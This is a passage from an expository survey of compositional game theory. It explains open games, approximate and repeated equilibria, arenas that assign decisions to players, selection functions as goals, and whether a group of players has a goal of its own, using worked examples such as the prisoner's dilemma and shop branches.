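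A strategy for G∞ assigns a one-round strategy profile to every finite list of earlier moves. Permanent retaliation, for instance, assigns cooperation to any list without a defection and defection to all others. Playing a strategy produces an infinite sequence of moves, and the continuation k assigns a utility to the whole sequence. The construction therefore doesn't require discounting or any other particular way of combining payoffs from separate rounds.

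A strategy σ is an equilibrium of G∞ for the continuation k if it passes two tests:

- The first-round part of σ is an equilibrium of G when each move y gets the utility of the infinite sequence that starts with y and continues as σ prescribes.
- For every possible first-round move y′, the rest of σ is an equilibrium of G∞ for the continuation that remains after y′.

This definition is circular, since the second test refers to equilibria of G∞. More than one collection of equilibria might satisfy it, and Ghani and his co-authors take the largest. The smallest would be useless because it would be empty. It would admit a strategy only after admitting the strategies for later rounds, and there is no last round to start from.

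Taking the largest collection also provides a method of proof. To show that a strategy is an equilibrium, it is enough to find a collection of situations in which the current round passes the first test and every move leads to another situation in the collection. Permanent retaliation needs only two kinds of situation. If nobody has defected, the round has the context in the table above, and cooperation passes. If somebody has defected, the context is the original payoff table with a constant added to every entry, and defection passes. Payoffs from earlier rounds don't matter, because later moves can't change them.

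If every continuation is allowed, a strategy can satisfy the definition without being optimal. Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 in each round and gets a payoff of 1 for choosing 1 infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. "Always choose 0" passes both tests, because changing the choice in any one round doesn't affect the payoff, yet "always choose 1" gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The definition covers only changes in a single round, so it doesn't rule out a strategy that can be improved only by making infinitely many changes. This can't happen if the payoffs in each round are bounded and the player discounts them. Choices far in the future then matter so little that any profitable series of changes must include a finite series that is also profitable, and therefore at least one profitable change in a single round.

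The restriction to games that pass utility back unchanged also comes from the absence of a last round. In a finite sequence of games, a response starts at the last game and passes back through the earlier ones. An infinite sequence has no last game, and the equation that should determine the response can have many solutions. Ghani and his co-authors avoid this problem by fixing the response in advance.

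### Approximate equilibria

Exact best responses are often unrealistic, because payoffs may be uncertain or too expensive to calculate. The usual definition of approximate play accepts any option whose payoff is within some amount ε of the best. Ghani adjusts the payoffs instead, as he does when measuring the distance between components. For a selection function s, he defines a more tolerant version, Tεs:

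x is acceptable to Tεs under k if x is acceptable to s under some k′ that differs from k by at most ε at every option.

When the food truck can earn 3 at A and 2 at B, B is acceptable under the usual definition only if ε is at least 1. Under Ghani's definition, ε = 0.5 is enough, because lowering A's payoff by 0.5 and raising B's by 0.5 makes them equal. For a maximiser, his ε therefore allows a shortfall of up to 2ε in the usual sense. His definition has the advantage of also applying to players who aren't maximisers.

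Both definitions measure the loss in payoff. Ghani first intended to measure how far a move is from the best move instead, but found that the mathematics behaved less well.

The definition extends to open games without changing their strategies, play or coplay. A profile is an equilibrium of TεG in the context (x, k) if it is an equilibrium of G in (x, k′) for some k′ within ε of k.

For games in parallel, if the sets of moves are finite, approximating the pair gives the same result as approximating each game and then combining them:

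Tε(G ⊗ H) = TεG ⊗ TεH

This is less obvious than it may look, because the left side requires one altered payoff table that works for both players at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player who cooperates with a cooperator could gain 1 by defecting, so an ε of 0.5 is enough to make either player content. To make both content with mutual cooperation, we change the first player's payoffs only where the second cooperates, and the second player's payoffs only where the first cooperates:

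| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| First defects | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every payoff is within 0.5 of the original, and mutual cooperation is now an exact equilibrium. The two sets of changes don't conflict, because they affect different players' payoffs. Ghani's general proof uses the same construction.

Tolerances don't add up across players who move simultaneously. When someone approximates the same component twice, with tolerances of ε and then δ, the tolerances can add up, but to no more than ε + δ. Even a small tolerance can allow a very different outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 0.5 allows mutual cooperation, whereas both players defect in the exact equilibrium.

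### Approximation in sequence

Sequential games need another restriction because the first game's payoffs pass through the second game's coplay function, which could magnify a small error. Ghani therefore requires every lens to be short, meaning that a change in the response never causes a larger change in what the lens sends back. The decision process with u(s, w) = p(s) + βw satisfies this condition and shrinks errors. With β = 0.9, an error of 1 in the final value becomes 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. A lens that converts dollars into cents is not short, because it turns an error of 1 into an error of 100.

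For short lenses, Ghani proves that every approximate equilibrium of a sequential composite is also an equilibrium of the composite of the approximated games, with the same ε. He thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable, and the following example shows that it is false. Suppose a worker chooses method *a* or *b* and hands the work to an office. The office delivers the same report to a client either way and passes the client's payment back to the worker, with a bonus of 1 for method *b*.

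If we approximate the worker separately with ε = 0.5, method *a* is acceptable, because we can raise *a*'s payoff and lower *b*'s. If we approximate the whole system, we can change only the client's payment. This changes the worker's payoff by the same amount under both methods, so *b* stays ahead by 1 and *a* is never acceptable. Approximating the parts of a sequential game includes every approximate equilibrium of the whole but, as in this example, may also include profiles that are not approximate equilibria of the whole.

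These extensions don't automatically work together. Ghani leaves probabilistic games, games built from optics, and infinite repetition to future work. Bolt and colleagues say that external choice, which makes the next game depend on an earlier move, is not well understood for Bayesian games. To study approximate play in a repeated game with private information, a researcher would first have to extend the theory.

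## Where is the agent in an open game?

An open game has strategy profiles, a play function, a coplay function and best responses, but none of these identifies the players. To find out how many players a game has, or which choices belong to the same player, a modeller has to go back to the diagram the game came from.

### Games without players

The oddest consequence, described earlier, is that the two-player prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which a single player picks a number from 1 to 4. Ghani and colleagues attribute this to their rule for treating games as equal when their strategy profiles match. But even in a double category, which keeps the two games separate, an invertible map between them preserves play, coplay and best responses. In either structure, the definition of an open game does not include the number of players.

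In practice, modellers treat each decision as a player, which works well as long as every player moves only once.

### Two managers or one owner

Suppose a shop has two branches, and each must choose ordering system A or B. The shop earns the following amounts:

| | Second branch uses A | Second branch uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First branch uses A | 1 | 0 |
| First branch uses B | 0 | 2 |

First, suppose each branch has its own manager, and both managers receive the whole shop's earnings as their payoff. If both branches use A, each manager's continuation is k(A) = 1 and k(B) = 0, so neither wants to switch alone. If both use B, it is k(A) = 0 and k(B) = 2, and again neither wants to switch alone. The managers can therefore get stuck at (A, A), even though they want the same thing and both would prefer (B, B).

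If one owner chooses both systems, the owner compares all four pairs and picks (B, B). The pair (A, A) is not an equilibrium, because the owner can change both choices together.

The two versions have the same moves and payoffs and differ only in which changes a single player can make. Nash equilibrium requires testing changes to a player's whole strategy. If a modeller represents the owner by two decisions in parallel, the joining rules test changes to only one decision at a time and wrongly accept (A, A). Capucci (2021), in *Games with players*, counts this among the long-standing problems with open games.

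The modeller could instead merge the two choices into one decision with four options. That works here, but not if something happens between the choices. For example, a supplier might set a price after seeing the first branch's choice, and the owner might see that price before choosing for the second branch. A single decision has only one observation and one move, so it can't represent both choices in this case.

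Subgame perfection helps if the owner chooses for the branches in turn and remembers the first choice. The plan "choose A, then A whatever happened" isn't subgame perfect, because A is a bad choice after B. Once the owner plans to follow B with B, choosing B first is worth 2 and choosing A first is worth at most 1. This argument fails when the choices are simultaneous, because the owner can't see one choice before making the other.

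In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci and colleagues illustrate the problem with two game trees. The first has three players, who each choose L or R once, and the first and third players always receive the same payoff. All three choosing L is a Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 1, 3 and 1. The second tree gives the third player's decision to the first player. Choosing L everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because the first player gets more by switching both decisions to R.

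### Arenas

Capucci and colleagues solve the problem by splitting an open game into an arena, which contains the rules and the flow of information, and a selection function, which contains the players' goals. They call the combination an open game with agency.

An arena is a parametrised lens, which is a lens with an extra port. Let Σ be a set of strategy profiles and W a set of rewards. A parametrised lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) with parameters (Σ, W) is an ordinary lens from (Σ × X, W × S) to (Y, R), so it consists of two functions:

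- a forward function v: Σ × X → Y
- a backward function u: Σ × X × R → W × S

The forward function is the play function. The backward function returns an element of S to whatever came before the game, as the coplay function did, and an element of W to the players. In a string diagram, strategies enter and rewards leave through the top of the box, while the other wires stay on the left and right.

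The original definition had no place for W. In the new version, the arena for a single decision takes a strategy, outputs the move and returns the payoff to the player. It doesn't specify what the player wants to do with the payoff. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, by Capucci and colleagues, notes that this separation of agents from decisions agrees with classical game theory, whereas the original open games conflate the two.

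Let one arena go from (X, S) to (Y, R) with parameters (Σ₁, W₁), and another from (Y, R) to (Z, Q) with parameters (Σ₂, W₂). Their sequential composite goes from (X, S) to (Z, Q) and has parameters (Σ₁ × Σ₂, W₁ × W₂). Moves pass forward and responses pass back as they do in ordinary lenses. On the way back, each arena also returns a reward to its own players.

Arenas in parallel run separately, and their strategies and rewards again form pairs. Neither operation uses any information about goals.

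### Assigning decisions to players

The arena for the two branches has strategies {A, B} × {A, B} and rewards ℝ × ℝ, whether the branches have two managers or one owner. An operation called reparametrisation distinguishes the two cases by attaching a lens to the top port.

Suppose an arena has parameters (Σ, W), and a lens from (Σ′, W′) to (Σ, W) has forward function f: Σ′ → Σ and backward function g: Σ′ × W → W′. The lens turns this arena into a new one with parameters (Σ′, W′). When the new arena receives a strategy σ′, it runs the old arena with f(σ′), collects the reward w and returns g(σ′, w) to the player.

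To put both branches under one owner, the modeller chooses an f that leaves the pair of choices unchanged and a g that combines the two rewards into one. Both rewards already equal the whole shop's earnings, so g can return either of them. If each reward were the profit of one branch, g would add them. Capucci and colleagues suggest the same construction for a coalition that shares its profits. With this construction, the player sees only the total, so the player's goal cannot depend on the separate amounts.

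Another lens makes a player choose the same move in two places. In sequential matching pennies, the second player has four strategies, each giving a reply to heads and a reply to tails. If the second player can't see the first coin, the two replies must be the same. The modeller enforces this by attaching a lens that copies one face into both replies. Only "always heads" and "always tails" remain, and the game loses both of its non-random equilibria, as it should. The translation from game trees uses such a lens for every hidden move.

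When a game has many players, it helps to label each strategy set and reward set with its player's name. Joining two arenas can then produce two labels for one player, such as "the supplier in the first market" and "the supplier in the second market". Regrouping merges these labels, so that the player has a single strategy covering both appearances. It only rearranges wires at the top of the diagram, so it can link decisions that are far apart in the game. Capucci says regrouping is needed because an arena can be defined locally but an agent can't, since an agent may act at several distant points.

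Sometimes it is unclear which player a choice should belong to, as when the players may choose which of several arenas to play in. Capucci and colleagues show how to combine the arenas, but find no natural rule for who makes the choice, so the modeller must supply one. In their voting example, each player's strategy contains a vote and a plan for every arena. The lens on the top port counts the votes and sends the players to the arena with a majority, or to a default if there is no majority.

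### Goals as selection functions

An arena has no equilibria of its own because it doesn't include any goals. Each player's goal is a selection function ε, which takes a function k from options X to outcomes R and returns a set ε(k) of acceptable options. Three examples show the range:

- Maximising: argmax(k) contains every x for which k(x) ≥ k(x′) for all x′ in X.
- Fixed point: when the options and outcomes are the same set, fix(k) contains every x for which k(x) = x. If there is no such x, it contains every option.
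- Threshold: for a level t, the acceptable options are those for which k(x) ≥ t.

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, use the fixed-point function in a version of the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest. Three judges each vote for contestant A or B, and the majority wins. The first judge wants A to win. The other two want only to have voted for the winner.

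If the other two judges split their votes, the second judge's vote decides the contest, so k(A) = A and k(B) = B. Both options are fixed points, and either vote is acceptable. If the other two both vote for A, then A wins anyway, so k(A) = k(B) = A. Only A is a fixed point, and the second judge must vote for A.

The game has four equilibria, and in all of them the second and third judges vote alike. The first judge's vote then can't change the result, so either vote is acceptable to that judge. If the second and third judges disagree, the first judge decides the contest in favour of A, and the judge who voted for B would rather have voted for A.

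No utility function on the outcomes can reproduce this goal. When both other judges vote for A, either vote leads to the same outcome, so a maximiser who cares only about outcomes must accept both votes or neither, but the fixed-point judge accepts only the vote for A. An economist can get around this by treating the full list of votes as the outcome and giving each list a payoff. There are eight such lists with three judges but more than a million with twenty, and a reader would find it hard to recover the judges' simple motive from a table of that many payoffs.

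The same function describes Ann and Ben, who want to meet at the station or the park. Each friend's outcome is the place the other chooses. If Ben goes to the park, Ann's continuation returns "park" for both of her options, so her only fixed point is the park. The equilibria are the two profiles in which they meet, and the model needs no numerical payoffs. *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018) studies open games built from players like these, who want their move to match the outcome.

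Threshold goals come closer to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) mention satisficing as one of several kinds of behaviour that don't fit full maximisation. They want a common language for models of such behaviour and don't try to determine which model describes people best.

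A selection function can be any rule, including the habitual driver's rule of accepting site A in every context. Calling every such rule a goal stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. To separate purposes from habits, we would need to put further conditions on the rule.

### Computing the equilibria

To solve an open game with agency in a context (x, k), we first find the reward for each strategy profile σ. We run the arena forward from x with σ, apply k to the resulting move, and send the response back through the arena. Let K(σ) be the reward that comes out of the top port. The equilibria are the profiles in ε(K).

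With several players, ε is the Nash product of their selection functions. It accepts a profile when each player's selection function accepts that player's choice, given the others' choices. For the two managers, K(A, A) = (1, 1), K(B, B) = (2, 2) and K is (0, 0) otherwise, so the Nash product of two argmax functions accepts (A, A) and (B, B). For the owner, K returns one number for each pair, and a single argmax accepts only (B, B).

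The effect of merging the players depends on their goals:

| Goal | Accepted by two managers | Accepted by one owner |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | (A, A) and (B, B) | (B, B) |
| Within 0.5 of the maximum | (A, A) and (B, B) | (B, B) |
| At least 1 | (A, A) and (B, B) | (A, A) and (B, B) |
| At least 2 | (B, B) | (B, B) |

The boundary between players makes no difference in the last two rows, because a threshold player looks only at the payoff received, which here is the same for everyone. A maximiser, or a player who accepts anything close to the maximum, compares the payoff with the alternatives, and the owner has more alternatives than either manager.

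Capucci and colleagues apply the same method to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who each maximise their own payoff both defect. A single player who makes both moves and receives the sum of the payoffs gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one side defects and 2 for mutual defection, so that player cooperates on both sides. Both cases use the same arena, but the modeller assigns its decisions to players differently.

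The prisoner's dilemma is also no longer the same as the game of picking a number from 1 to 4, because it has a pair of rewards and two selection functions, while the number game has one reward and one selection function. Every open game with agency still determines an ordinary open game, because K and ε together give an equilibrium set for each context. The players can't be recovered from the ordinary open game, because it doesn't determine an arena and a selection function.

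### A process between an environment and a controller

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* treats games as one case of a process steered by a controller. In a diagram, the environment is at the sides of the process and the controller is above it. The controller provides a parameter and receives feedback about it, just as players choose strategies and receive rewards. *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (Capucci and Myers, 2023) describes the same arrangement in engineering terms, as a plant coupled to a controller. The controller can also be a learning algorithm, as in the model of neural networks in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2024).

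To cover random processes and other settings where lenses fail, the general theory uses parametrised optics. For a set M of possible memories, the two halves of a parametrised optic are:

- a forward process from Σ × X to M × Y
- a backward process from M × R to W × S

Capucci and colleagues interpret the memory as the agents' private state, which links the feedback the agents receive to the action that caused it.

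The modeller chooses which wires belong at the top, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A parametrised lens is an ordinary lens with some of its wires drawn in a different direction. For example, suppose a function gives the first food truck's earnings from the locations of both trucks. A modeller can treat the second truck's location as a strategy that a player supplies or as a fact about the environment, and the function is the same either way. Capucci and colleagues accept this, remarking in a footnote that agency is a property of the model of a system and not of the system itself.

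### What the definition leaves out

Capucci lists three things an agent in this theory can do. It acts by supplying a strategy, observes through the rewards that come back, and evaluates with its selection function. He compares this with the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's definition of cybernetics as the study of systems that receive, store and process information and use it for control. By that standard, he says, parametrised lenses still lack storage and feedback.

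The agent also has no beliefs of its own. Its selection function receives K, which gives the true reward for every strategy it could use against the others' actual strategies. The basic definition has no way to represent a mistaken estimate of K. Bayesian open games give players beliefs, but they derive these from a prior that the modeller supplies.

The framework requires equally little for a player to persist over time. Regrouping assigns two decisions to one player by giving them the same label. It doesn't require a memory, a body or a lasting goal to connect them. If the shop changes hands between its two choices, the modeller has to decide whether the old and new owners count as one player.

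A selection function also lists the acceptable choices without describing how the agent finds them. In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) includes part of this process, the players' comparison of alternatives, in the game's own dynamics. This removes the need for a separate equilibrium condition and makes feedback in games resemble the training of gradient-based learners.

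Finally, the theory has no test for finding agents in a physical system. Suppose an observer sees that both branches use system A. The branches could have two maximising managers who are stuck, one owner who is content with earnings of 1, or one owner who always buys A out of habit. Watching the branches under other payoffs would rule out some of these explanations, but the theory doesn't specify which payoffs to try or when to stop. Classical game theory also takes its players as given, but open games with agency make this assumption explicit and let a modeller change the boundary between players without rebuilding the arena.

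### Why arenas compose and goals mostly don't

Capucci and colleagues call arenas the compositional part of their theory and describe selection functions as highly non-compositional. The exceptions are sequential and parallel composition. To compose two games with separate players in either way, the modeller joins their arenas and takes the Nash product of their selection functions. There is no such standard way to extend selection functions to reparametrisation or to the operations for choosing between arenas.

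In the shop example, suppose the modeller first gives each branch a maximising manager and then merges the managers into one owner. If the owner inherits the Nash product of the managers' goals, the owner accepts (A, A), which no maximiser would do. The correct goal is argmax over all four pairs, but the merger doesn't produce it, so the modeller has to specify it, knowing that the owner is also a maximiser.

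The difficulty comes from the direction of the lens that merges the branches, which turns a table of separate rewards into a table of single rewards for the owner. A goal that works on the owner's table can therefore also work on the original one, by converting the table first. This gives a second description of the prisoner's dilemma with one player, in which the arena is unchanged and the new selection function maximises the sum of the payoffs. The reverse conversion would have to split the owner's rewards into separate ones, but a total of 3 could have come from 0 and 3 or from 3 and 0.

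Capucci and colleagues therefore recommend building the whole arena first, then assigning its decisions to players, and attaching the goals last. This limits how far a finished component can be reused. If a player in one component also acts in another, each component's best responses are not enough to find the equilibria, because the player may profit from changing its actions in both at once. Equilibria are also harder to check when one player makes several decisions. If ten managers each choose between two systems, checking a plan means considering ten individual changes, but if one owner makes all ten choices, it means considering 1,023 alternative plans.

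For maximisers, the right goal after a merger seems obvious, since argmax has the same definition for every set of options. The instruction "every player maximises" gives the correct selection functions for both the managers and the owner. Capucci and colleagues leave open what kind of mathematical object such a uniform instruction is. A solution would let a modeller turn an arena into a game automatically, so games could compose as freely as arenas do.

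## Does a group of goal-seeking players have a goal of its own?

People often talk about what a company or a government wants. In the language of open games, a group's goal could be any of three things:

- **A selection function for the group.** This is a rule that takes any table of results and returns the joint strategies that are acceptable.
- **A utility function for the group.** This is one fixed function that turns the members' payoffs into a single number, so that the acceptable joint strategies are always the ones that maximise it.
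- **A single controller.** This is one agent who makes all the members' moves and can compare every combination of them.

Every group of players with selection functions has a group selection function, but a group of maximisers need not have a utility function or a controller of its own. Even sharing a payoff doesn't guarantee that the group will maximise it. The two branch managers both received the shop's whole earnings, but they could still end up using the worse ordering system.

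### The Nash product

The group selection function comes from the Nash product. Let ε be the first player's selection function, with options X and outcomes R, and let δ be the second player's, with options Y and outcomes S. A function k from X × Y to R × S gives both players' outcomes for every pair of choices. Write k₁ and k₂ for its two components. Capucci and colleagues define the Nash product ε ⊠ δ as follows:

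(x, y) belongs to (ε ⊠ δ)(k) when x belongs to ε(k₁(−, y)) and y belongs to δ(k₂(x, −)).

Here k₁(−, y) is the function that gives the first player's outcome for each of their options when the second player chooses y. For example, suppose the first food truck is at A and the second is at B. The first driver would get 3 at A and 1 at B, so argmax accepts A. The second driver would get 1.5 at A and 2 at B, so argmax accepts B. The Nash product therefore accepts (A, B).

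The Nash product takes a table of outcomes and returns a set of joint choices, so it is also a selection function, with options X × Y and outcomes R × S. A modeller can combine it with a third player's selection function in the same way, then a fourth's. Capucci and colleagues prove that for any number of payoff maximisers, the combined function returns exactly the Nash equilibria.

This is a weak sense of "goal", because even a habit counts as one. The group's rule can also return nothing when each member's rule always returns something. In matching pennies, each player has a best reply to anything the other might do, but no pair of choices is acceptable to both.

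### Equilibrium as the group's goal

If a group's goal is its Nash product, then its goal is to be in equilibrium. Hedges takes this idea literally in *The game semantics of game theory*, where an open game, as the System, wins its contest with the Environment by being in equilibrium. Several players with separate payoffs may control the System jointly. The contest has four steps:

1. The Environment chooses what the players observe.
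2. The System chooses a move.
3. The Environment chooses the System's payoffs.
4. The System chooses what to pass back to the Environment.

Someone who saw only these four choices couldn't tell which side had won. Whether a choice is optimal depends on what would have happened after a different one, so the result depends on both sides' complete strategies. Hedges acknowledges that game theory has no concept of winning, and that calling an optimal choice a win might not be meaningful there.

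The analyst also decides where the System ends. Hedges quotes an example in which Tom, Tim and Tony are talking in a room. From Tom's point of view, he is the System and the other two are the Environment, while from Tim's, Tim is the System. Similarly, an analyst can draw the boundary around one player, two players or the whole group, and each boundary gives a System with a different goal.

The System's goal can conflict with what its members want. In the prisoner's dilemma, the System wins if both players defect and loses if both cooperate, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. So this kind of group goal is only a condition that the players' strategies may satisfy, and no one need be trying to bring it about.

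### Why two maximisers have no joint utility function

Ghani and colleagues remark that an aggregate of two maximising agents "is not necessarily maximising". They give the prisoner's dilemma as the standard example, because a single agent in control of both players would cooperate. This shows that the pair doesn't maximise its total payoff, but it might still maximise something else. For instance, its behaviour is consistent with maximising the negative of the total payoff, which is highest when both players defect (−2), lower when one defects (−3) and lowest when both cooperate (−4).

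No fixed function w that assigns a number to each pair of payoffs is maximised at exactly the equilibria of every two-player game. We can show this by comparing the prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game where the players get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and 0 each if they choose differently.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, (D, D) is the only equilibrium, so it must have a higher value of w than (C, C). Therefore w(1, 1) > w(2, 2).
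- In the coordination game, (C, C) and (D, D) are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops to 0. Both must maximise w, so w(1, 1) = w(2, 2).

These two requirements contradict each other, so no such w exists. The same argument rules out any complete ranking of payoff pairs, whether or not it uses numbers.

Allowing w to depend on the players' moves as well as their payoffs doesn't help. In both games, each player gets 2 at (C, C) and 1 at (D, D), so w would still have to assign each of these outcomes the same value in both games. The games differ only in their payoffs when one player chooses C and the other chooses D.

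A weaker requirement is that every profile that maximises w be an equilibrium whenever the game has one. A third game rules this out too. In that game, each player gets 1.5 when the players choose differently, so (C, C) is the only equilibrium.

| Game | Both choose C | Both choose D | They choose differently | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3 for D, 0 for C | (D, D) |
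| Coordination game | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Third game | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | (C, C) |

The prisoner's dilemma requires (D, D) to have a higher value than (C, C), and the third game requires the opposite. A single controller who maximised the sum of the payoffs would choose (C, C) in all three games.

For any one game that has an equilibrium, an analyst can easily define a function that only the equilibria maximize, by giving each equilibrium the value 1 and every other profile the value 0. But the analyst must solve the game before defining this function and must change it whenever the payoffs change, so they can't use it to explain or predict what the group will do in a new game.

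The table also shows why w fails. A utility function gives each profile a value that doesn't depend on the rest of the table, whereas whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on what each player could get by changing alone. In a game with two players and two moves each, the Nash product compares (D, D) with (C, D) and (D, C), but never with (C, C), because both players would have to change to reach it. Each comparison also counts only the payoff of the player who changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 while the other loses 2, but only the gain affects the decision.

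### Goals that survive combination

Some goals don't require comparing options. A player who wants a payoff of at least 2 only needs to know the payoff of the option they chose. We call a goal self-contained if whether an option is acceptable depends only on that option and its outcome. Such a goal is a fixed set G of acceptable option-outcome pairs, so x is acceptable under k when (x, k(x)) belongs to G.

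The Nash product of two self-contained goals, G and H, is also self-contained. This follows in two lines from the definition, in a derivation made here rather than taken from a published theorem:

(x, y) is acceptable under k when (x, k₁(x, y)) belongs to G and (y, k₂(x, y)) belongs to H.

Both conditions depend only on the joint option (x, y) and the joint outcome k(x, y).

Thresholds are the simplest case. If one player wants at least t and the other wants at least u, the pair's goal is for the first to get at least t and the second at least u. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with the same threshold accept the following profiles:

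| Threshold for each player | Acceptable profiles |
|---|---|
| 1 | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| 2 | (C, C) |
| 3 | None |

Two players who each want at least 2 therefore accept only mutual cooperation, whereas two maximisers would both defect. This doesn't explain how they would come to cooperate. If both are defecting, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has an acceptable move.

Correct prediction is another self-contained goal. An agent who tries to predict a value accepts x when k(x) = x. *The algebra of predicting agents* proves that two such agents side by side, one predicting a value in X and the other a value in Y, are equivalent to one agent who predicts a pair in X × Y. They are equivalent because x = k₁(x, y) and y = k₂(x, y) both hold exactly when (x, y) = k(x, y). This is a special case of the derivation above, in which the group has the same goal as its members,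 applied to a pair, rather than only a goal of the same general kind.

The equivalence holds for equilibria but not for best responses. Suppose Ann is at the station and Ben is at the park, and each wants to be where the other is. Ann's best response is to go to the park and Ben's is to go to the station, so they miss each other again. A single agent choosing both locations would accept only the two profiles in which they meet. Bolt, Hedges and Winschel note that few results about open games are like this one in holding at equilibrium but not always outside it.

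The result also depends on what an agent does when no correct prediction is possible. In the version used for the beauty contest, the agent then accepts every option. This goal is no longer self-contained, because the agent has to check whether any other option is a correct prediction before it can decide whether an option is acceptable. Suppose the first player's outcome is always the opposite of their choice, while the second player's outcome is always A. The first player can't predict correctly, so they accept both options, while the second accepts only A. The pair therefore accepts two profiles. A single agent predicting both outcomes can never be right about the first, so it would accept all four.

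A self-contained group goal may be impossible to achieve in a particular game. Ghani and colleagues build three games in which each player's outcome is the other player's choice. If both players want to match their outcome, the acceptable profiles are (A, A) and (B, B). If both want to differ from it, the acceptable profiles are (A, B) and (B, A). If one wants to match and the other to differ, the game is equivalent to matching pennies and no profile is acceptable. This last pair of players still has a group goal, which it could achieve if the outcomes were different. For example, if both players received A whatever they chose, the player who wants to match could choose A and the other could choose B.

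### The same players in different surroundings

The pair in the prisoner's dilemma might seem to have a tendency to defect. To test this, suppose that anyone who defects must pay a charge of 2. In an open game, this is a lens between each player and the payoff function. Its forward function passes the move on unchanged, and its backward function subtracts 2 from the payoff if the move was D:

v(x) = x

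u(x, r) = r if x = C, and r − 2 if x = D

The players now face these payoffs:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating now gives a player 1 more than defecting, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Neither player pays the charge in equilibrium, so each gets the full 2.

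Without the charge, defecting always gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so both players cooperate if the charge is above 1 and defect if it is below 1. At exactly 1, they are indifferent and all four profiles are equilibria.

The two players and their Nash product are the same throughout, and only the function k changes. Behaviour in a single game is therefore not enough to infer a group goal. An observer might conclude that the pair seeks conflict after seeing only the game without the charge, or cooperation after seeing only the game with it.

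Sharing payoffs has a similar effect. If each player receives the sum of the original payoffs, each gets 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one does, and 2 when both defect. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the players reach the same result as a single controller would. Sharing payoffs doesn't work in every game, as the branch managers example shows, because it changes each player's payoffs without letting the players change their moves together.

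### Potential games

In some games, the players do behave somewhat like a group with a utility function. These are called potential games, and the economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave them their standard treatment in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is a function Φ on strategy profiles such that, whenever one player changes strategy, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's payoff. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, this means:

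u₁(x′, y) − u₁(x, y) = Φ(x′, y) − Φ(x, y)

u₂(x, y′) − u₂(x, y) = Φ(x, y′) − Φ(x, y)

A profile is then an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise Φ by changing only their own strategy. In a finite potential game, some profile maximises Φ, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Players who improve their payoffs one at a time will eventually reach such an equilibrium, because each improvement raises Φ and Φ takes only finitely many values.

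The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. Switching from cooperation to defection always raises a player's payoff by 1, so the potential Φ can be the number of players who defect. In this sense the pair maximises the number of defections, although neither player cares about that number.

The food truck game has a potential too. If Φ is 0 when both trucks are at A, it must be 0.5 when they are at different sites and −1.5 when both are at B. Φ is largest at (A, B) and (B, A), the game's two equilibria.

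In other potential games, some equilibria don't maximise Φ. When two branch managers both receive the shop's whole earnings, those earnings are a potential Φ. Φ is 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. Only (B, B) maximises Φ, but (A, A) is also an equilibrium because neither manager can raise Φ by switching alone.

Matching pennies has no potential. If both coins start on heads, the first player is winning. The second player gains 1 by switching to tails, and the first then gains 1 by doing the same. The second then gains 1 by switching back to heads, and the first gains 1 by following. Both coins are back where they started, but Φ would have had to rise by 4.

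Potential games don't contradict the proof that maximisers have no joint utility function, because a potential is defined for a whole game, including its payoffs, and not for the pair of players alone. With a charge of c on defection, switching to defection changes a player's payoff by 1 − c, so the potential becomes (1 − c) times the number of defectors. At c = 2, this is minus the number of defectors, so mutual cooperation maximises it. A modeller who changes how the players are connected to their payoffs must therefore find a new potential, which may not exist.

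### Gluing goals together

Besides the Nash product, another way to combine goals is to take a colimit, a general construction in category theory for gluing objects together along the maps between them. For example, one can put two sets side by side to make a larger set, then merge some of its elements. To do the same with selection functions, researchers first have to decide what counts as a map between two goals.

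In the CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024), Hedges uses a lens that translates the first player's options into the second player's options, and translates outcomes in the other direction. The lens is a map from the first goal to the second if every option that satisfies the first goal translates into one that satisfies the second. Ghani reverses this condition, so that if a translated option satisfies the second goal, the original must satisfy the first. He found that his theory of approximation didn't work with Hedges's version.

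Hedges also lets the possible outcomes depend on the option chosen. For example, choosing a restaurant leads to some kind of meal, and choosing a cinema leads to some kind of film. With this change, he proves that any collection of selection functions has a colimit, whatever maps connect them. His proof uses the fact that two goals for the same options can be merged by accepting whatever either goal accepts. Translating the merged goal gives the same result as merging the translated goals.

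Hedges leaves the calculation of colimits to later work, but the simplest case, with no maps between the two goals, is easy to work out. Suppose one food truck driver chooses between sites worth 3 and 2 in one town, and another chooses between sites worth 5 and 1 in a second town. The colimit combines all four sites into one list, where a site is acceptable if the driver for its town would accept it. The sites worth 3 and 5 are therefore both acceptable, while a maximiser choosing from the whole list would accept only the site worth 5. So this way of combining two maximisers doesn't produce a maximiser either.

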